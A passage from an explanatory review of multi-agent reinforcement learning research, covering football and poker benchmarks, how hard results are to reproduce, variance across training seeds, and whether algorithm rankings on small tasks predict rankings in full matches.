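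The matches also included less physical uncertainty than the simulator can provide. Players had a limited view, but Qin and colleagues turned off visual noise, random variation in how the ball and players moved, and wind. HELIOS-base also handled kick-offs, free kicks and corners. These were reasonable choices for a first experiment, since the agents were losing heavily anyway. But the results give little evidence of how agents cope with noisy physics, which is a main reason to use such a simulator.

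More training might help, since thirty million steps is less than a third of what Song and colleagues used for their football teams. TiZero also needed a graded set of easier tasks to get started.

### Standard settings and repeated results

Song and colleagues wanted to make football studies comparable without making the game smaller. They found that researchers had used different scenarios, environment settings and measures of success, so they standardized all three. Each scenario has a single difficulty level, and all outfield players use the original 19 actions. They measure success by win rate. A practice attack ends as soon as the other team wins the ball, so the agents don't have to learn to defend. In full matches, the teams change ends at half-time.

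They also tested whether players should share a network, which earlier studies had handled differently. Giving each player its own network slightly helped in some scenarios and hurt in the counterattacks, but it took much longer than having all players share one.

Researchers can also save computation by sharing trained agents. Song and colleagues released trained teams with different playing styles, so others can test against varied opponents without training them first. On the online ranking they describe, 119 users had submitted 486 eleven-a-side agents, which had played 23,562 matches.

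Their benchmark covers cooperation against a fixed bot. They left a similar benchmark for competitive training to future work, partly because long self-play runs have many sources of randomness and need a great deal of computing. TiZero uses competitive training, and few groups have the resources to repeat it to see whether another run ends at the same level.

Experiments are easier to repeat in small games, but the results may still not match. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, tried to reproduce published results with the library's own algorithms, mostly in Kuhn and Leduc poker. They usually matched or beat the best exploitability reported for OpenSpiel's version of the algorithm.

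The default settings were often not good enough. A neural version of CFR did worse than the original, which used decision trees, until Walton and Lisy lowered its learning rate to 0.001. Three policy gradient methods reached about the same exploitability after ten million iterations as in the earlier study, but their learning curves had a different shape. The PSRO results followed the published curves but did not match them exactly.

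Exploitability descent, which repeatedly computes the opponent's best response and adjusts the policy to do better against it, failed more seriously. With a neural network, it worked in Kuhn poker, but in larger games, including Leduc, it behaved inconsistently and sometimes didn't improve at all. The version that stored its policy in a table worked as expected, which suggests that the problem was in how the network was trained. Walton and Lisy suggested that updating the network several times for each best response might help, but did not test this.

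Even in a game as small as Leduc, careful researchers couldn't reproduce every result. The game's simplicity helped them find the problem, because they could try many settings, compare the network with a table, and be sure that a worse score meant worse play. When a football team wins less often than the published one, there are many more possible explanations.

Repetition matters even more when runs vary widely. In one of R2D-RL's practice attacks, where the attackers can pass to a supporting teammate, QMIX scored in 86% of attempts after one training run and in none after the other two, so the 29% average is far from the result of any single run. Song and colleagues used five random seeds for most scenarios but only three for the eleven-a-side match, presumably because it takes more computation. Environments that need the most computation therefore tend to get the fewest repetitions, even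 when their results vary the most.

### Whether rankings carry over from small tasks to large ones

If the best algorithm in a small environment were usually the best in a large one, researchers could save compute by doing most of their work in the small environment and using the large one only for a final check. None of these teams set out to test whether this is true, but some of their results are relevant.

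The football benchmark includes seven algorithms, five of them policy gradient methods. QMIX came second in pass-and-shoot, the easiest scenario, but never won the full match. The corner scenario was a better guide to the full match, since QMIX came last there and QPLEX second to last. A researcher who tested only on pass-and-shoot would have picked an algorithm that fails in the full match.

The smaller tasks were less helpful for choosing among the five policy gradient methods. The Multi-Agent Transformer came first in both the hard counterattack and the eleven-a-side match, but the order of the other methods differed between the two.

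| Algorithm | Hard counterattack, win rate | Eleven-a-side match, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent Transformer | 87.0 | 59.7 |
| MAPPO | 81.3 | 45.4 |
| A2PO | 80.7 | 50.1 |
| HAPPO | 75.2 | 52.1 |
| IPPO | 71.6 | 52.7 |

HAPPO and A2PO are versions of PPO that update the players one after another. The same algorithm comes first in both columns, but the other four are in reverse order. The rank correlation between the columns is zero, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the opposite order. With five algorithms, and only three training runs each for the full match, this could easily be chance. MAPPO's win rate in the match is only 7 percentage points below IPPO's, and the figures for single runs varied by several points.

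R2D-RL reports another reversal in rankings. In its hardest practice attack, against a compact defence, QMIX scored in 49% of attempts and MAPPO in 31%, with the same rewards and restrictions on actions. In the full match, MAPPO did better than random play and QMIX did worse. MAPPO had also done better than QMIX in an easier attack, so a harder small task isn't always a better guide to the full match. Qin and colleagues also cite an earlier case in RoboCup where methods that had learned to keep possession in a small area did not transfer directly to attacking in half of the pitch.

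The choice of game can matter as much as its size. QMIX did more damage than MAPPO in all seven settings of Mini Honor of Kings, while MAPPO did better in most of the football scenarios. The dragon fight in Mini Honor of Kings rewards all damage immediately, whereas a football team may wait a whole match for a goal. Immediate rewards may suit QMIX better, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

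Small tasks so far seem more useful for ruling out an algorithm than for choosing between good ones, and only when the task is hard enough. Testing this directly would not take an especially large amount of compute. Ten training runs of the eleven-a-side match for each of the five policy gradient methods would occupy the football server for 25 days, or about 77,000 core-hours. That is less than a tenth of what TiZero used, and the matching runs on the small scenarios would add little.
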